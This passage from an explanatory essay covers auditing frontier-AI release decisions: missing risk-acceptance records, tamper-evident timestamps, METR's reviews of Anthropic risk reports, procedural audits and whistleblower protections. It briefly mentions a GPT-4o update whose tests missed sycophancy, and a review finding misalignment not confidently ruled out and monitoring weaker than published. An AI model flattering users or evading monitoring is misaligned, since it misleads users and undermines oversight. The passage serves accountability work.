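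On its own, the blank beside C could mean that everybody missed the gap or that someone dealt with it in an unrecorded phone call. But Brody's dissent in the record for A mentions that nobody had run C, and Haverkamp signed that page on 10 March, so somebody noticed the gap before the release. It is still unclear whether Haverkamp accepted it, because Decision 41 covers only criterion A and she may have meant to deal with C separately and forgotten. A fair entry would be "known by 10 March; no decision found", followed by an interview.

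The auditor also needs to check the nine passes, since nobody makes a decision about a criterion they believe the model has met. If one of the nine is wrong, rechecking three at random gives a one in three chance of finding it. It makes sense to recheck all nine, since the list is so short.

### Gaps that are missing from the list

Comparing criteria with results cannot reveal that a criterion is missing. None of OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so even a perfect comparison would have missed it.

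A listed criterion can also cover too little. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that discovering it retroactively worsened its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. A reviewer could truthfully tick "filters active on the public product" while another route to the model remained unfiltered. A separate line for each place where people use the model would at least have listed those platforms for someone to check.

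Companies can reduce the problem by recording where each criterion came from. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, has a key that marks which passages derive from the EU's Code of Practice, which from California's SB 53 and which from neither. An auditor can compare a list marked this way with the law and look for duties that have no matching line. This finds requirements the company forgot, but not dangers that no rule covers. To find those dangers, somebody has to read incident reports, look at what other developers test for and ask staff what worries them.

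Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic difficulty. She argues that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that it is premature to talk about auditing them. She would prefer outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risk and gather evidence on them. Her objection does not affect criterion A, since two people who read the same test result will agree that 91% is less than 95%. It is serious for a criterion such as "the model is adequately aligned", which two honest reviewers could mark differently. An auditor can still establish who marked it, when and on what evidence.

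### Proving when someone wrote a record

A complete set of decisions proves little if someone wrote and backdated them after an accident. Haverkamp's record is dated 10 March, but someone could have typed that date later.

Most document systems keep a version history, which lists each edit with its author and time. That is often enough for an ordinary dispute. But the company runs the system, and an administrator may be able to delete versions or change the clock. In Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, people can give a change any date and rewrite earlier history. Readers can detect such rewriting if they can compare the history with a copy held outside the company. Without that copy, they have to trust whoever controls the history for the order of events.

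Stronger methods use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a document. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a document of any length. If someone changed "91%" to "94%" in Haverkamp's record, the fingerprint would be completely different, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second document with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, so the company could publish it on 10 March, keep the record private, and give the record to an investigator in 2027, who would recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. If the record is short enough for an outsider to guess its wording and test the guess, the company should add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint.

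A published hash proves that a record's exact text existed by the day of publication, but not that it was the only record. A company could publish the hashes of two records, one accepting the gap and one refusing to, and later produce whichever suited it.

To get a trusted timestamp, the company sends the fingerprint to an outside service, which attaches the time from its own clock and signs the result. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, a timestamp from a qualified service carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate. The timestamp still doesn't show whether the company made conflicting versions of the record.

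An append-only log deals with that doubt better. Each new entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone alters Decision 41, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in Decision 42. The company could recalculate every later entry to hide the change, so someone outside the company must hold a recent fingerprint from the log. An investigator who sees the whole log can then tell whether anyone has since changed or removed an earlier entry, and can ask about any entries that contradict each other. The log cannot show whether staff entered every decision. If Haverkamp accepted B by phone and nobody recorded it, the log would not reveal the omission.

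Depositing the record with a regulator is a stronger safeguard because the regulator holds the text itself, so the company cannot lose or replace it. The receipt does not prove that any official read the record or that the regulator agreed with it. The regulator must also securely store documents describing weaknesses that attackers would like to know about.

All these methods show only that a document existed by a certain date. A timestamp from 10 March proves that the record came before the release, but not that Haverkamp had read the page or that the figures on it are true. A timestamp from 13 March is ambiguous, because she may have signed on the 10th and filed the record late.

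### Was the stated reason the real one?

Dates cannot show why Haverkamp went ahead. She wrote that account monitoring would catch most of what the filter missed. The record would be the same if her real reason was a promise to the chief executive to launch before a competitor, and she chose the monitoring argument because it would look better in the file.

An investigator can test Haverkamp's stated reason indirectly. The company's computers may have logged when someone first calculated that monitoring had flagged 160 of the 180 prompts. If that happened on the evening of 10 March, hours after she had told the sales team that the launch was going ahead, she did not base her decision on that figure. Her later actions are also evidence. If she assigned nobody to review flagged accounts and never asked about the retrained filter, although her own conditions covered both, she probably gave little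 weight to her stated reason.

This kind of evidence is seldom conclusive. People often have several reasons for a decision and may not know which one led to it. An auditor can usually establish that the stated reason was available at the time and that the person acted as if it mattered, but should not claim more.

### What METR could and could not confirm

An outside reviewer has no launch date to meet, but depends on what the company is willing to share. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with access that varied widely from one review to the next.

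In its 2025 review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. It also used existing internal documents. Such documents are especially useful for establishing what people knew and when, because staff did not write them for a reviewer.

In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that accounted for them. METR kept the original review available and explained in an appendix how the two versions differ, so readers can see what the reviewers thought before the company responded.

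The October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

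That finding about monitoring shows what a private reading can add. But reviewers who have only the company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't tell whether the evidence is complete. Anything Anthropic overlooked would be missing from the internal version too. According to Anthropic's table of contents, the August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a company's own model is hardly an outside check on whether that company's models can be trusted.

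Access has since widened. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. If such access extends to staff messages, a reviewer could look for an e-mail proving that somebody knew of a gap. A Risk Report is unlikely to include such an e-mail.

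The wider access brought more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal which of them depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree.

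Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. She argues that otherwise nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic replies in effect that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows evaluators things it will not publish. Both have a point about research methods. The conflict is much milder for decision records, because the date an executive learned of a failed test reveals very little about how to train a model. A reviewer could report that three of twelve criteria were not met and one decision was missing without revealing a trade secret.

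METR's reviews of Anthropic mainly assess how large a risk is and how well the company has argued its case. They were not designed to establish whether a particular manager knew about a particular gap, and agreement that the risk is low does not show whether the manager knew.

### Procedural reviews and compulsory audits

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must arrange a full review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic judged that the overall trend met this threshold but its newest model did not, so it could argue that it doesn't have to arrange a review yet unless the trust requests one.

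In either case, reviewers would be in a stronger position than METR was in October. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Unless the review is private, Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified, and can bar them only from disclosing confidential information.

A separate promise by Anthropic is closer to comparing criteria with decisions. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission a third party to assess whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer at Haverkamp's company would pass A, because an authorised person signed before the release, and would object to C. The reviewer would not assess whether it was wise to let 20 attack prompts in 2,000 past both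 safeguards.

The policy calls for public reports from external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but it does not commit the company to publishing the results of the procedural review. Outsiders may therefore not learn whether the procedural reviewer found a missing decision. Publishing a list of the commitments checked, with a result for each, would take the company little effort.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so. How much these audits reveal about accepted risks will depend on what the auditors ask for. An auditor who reads only the current safety framework will learn whether the company has a sensible policy. To find a missing decision, the auditor needs the criteria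 in force on the day of each release, the results and the decisions. A company that starts collecting these in 2028 will have few of them for earlier releases.

### Reports from staff

Auditors mostly read files, so they are likely to miss a risk that somebody accepted by phone. An employee who heard the call can tell them about it. Even a mistaken report has some value, because it shows that at least one person was worried by the date it was made.

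Anthropic's policy, in the version effective since July 2026, lets staff who suspect that the company is not complying with it report their concerns anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, the options must also include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct what it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. The board receives a quarterly update that also covers unsubstantiated reports, and the company must promptly tell it about any confirmed case with a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

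Suppose Haverkamp's company had the same procedure. On 16 March Brody reports that the model was released without evaluation C and that she can find no decision about it. The investigator interviews Haverkamp four days after the release, while she still remembers her calls and before anyone knows whether the gap has done harm. If Haverkamp says she accepted the risk on the phone on 11 March, and the other person on the call independently confirms it, the file will contain a late but fairly reliable account of an unwritten acceptance. If she had forgotten about C, the file will show that the omission was an oversight.

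These duties begin when the company receives a report. An informal conversation does not by itself trigger an investigation. If Brody mentions C to a senior colleague over lunch, the colleague may take it for grumbling, while Brody believes she has raised the alarm. Nobody investigates or writes anything down. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that staff had no concerns. The distinction is still reasonable up to a point, because people need to be able to discuss doubts without starting a formal inquiry each time. A manager who hears a specific allegation could ask, "Do you want to report this?" and note the answer.

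Reporting can expose an unwritten risk acceptance or a result that never reached the head of safety, but it will not reveal a gap that every employee missed.

### Legal protection for people who report

An employer's promise not to retaliate is easier to rely on if a court can enforce it. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

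Tran and Brody would probably qualify because they test safeguards against weapons misuse. Their protection would be clearest if the 95% requirement were in the company's published framework, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it. If the figure appeared only in an internal release policy, they would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the weak filter created a substantial danger, which is harder when monitoring catches most of what gets through. These provisions would not cover a salesperson who overheard the phone call, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

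In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors and former employees, and allows them to report to an authority without first telling the company. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A European colleague of Brody's would need reasonable grounds to believe that the release had broken the Act, not just the company's own 95% target.
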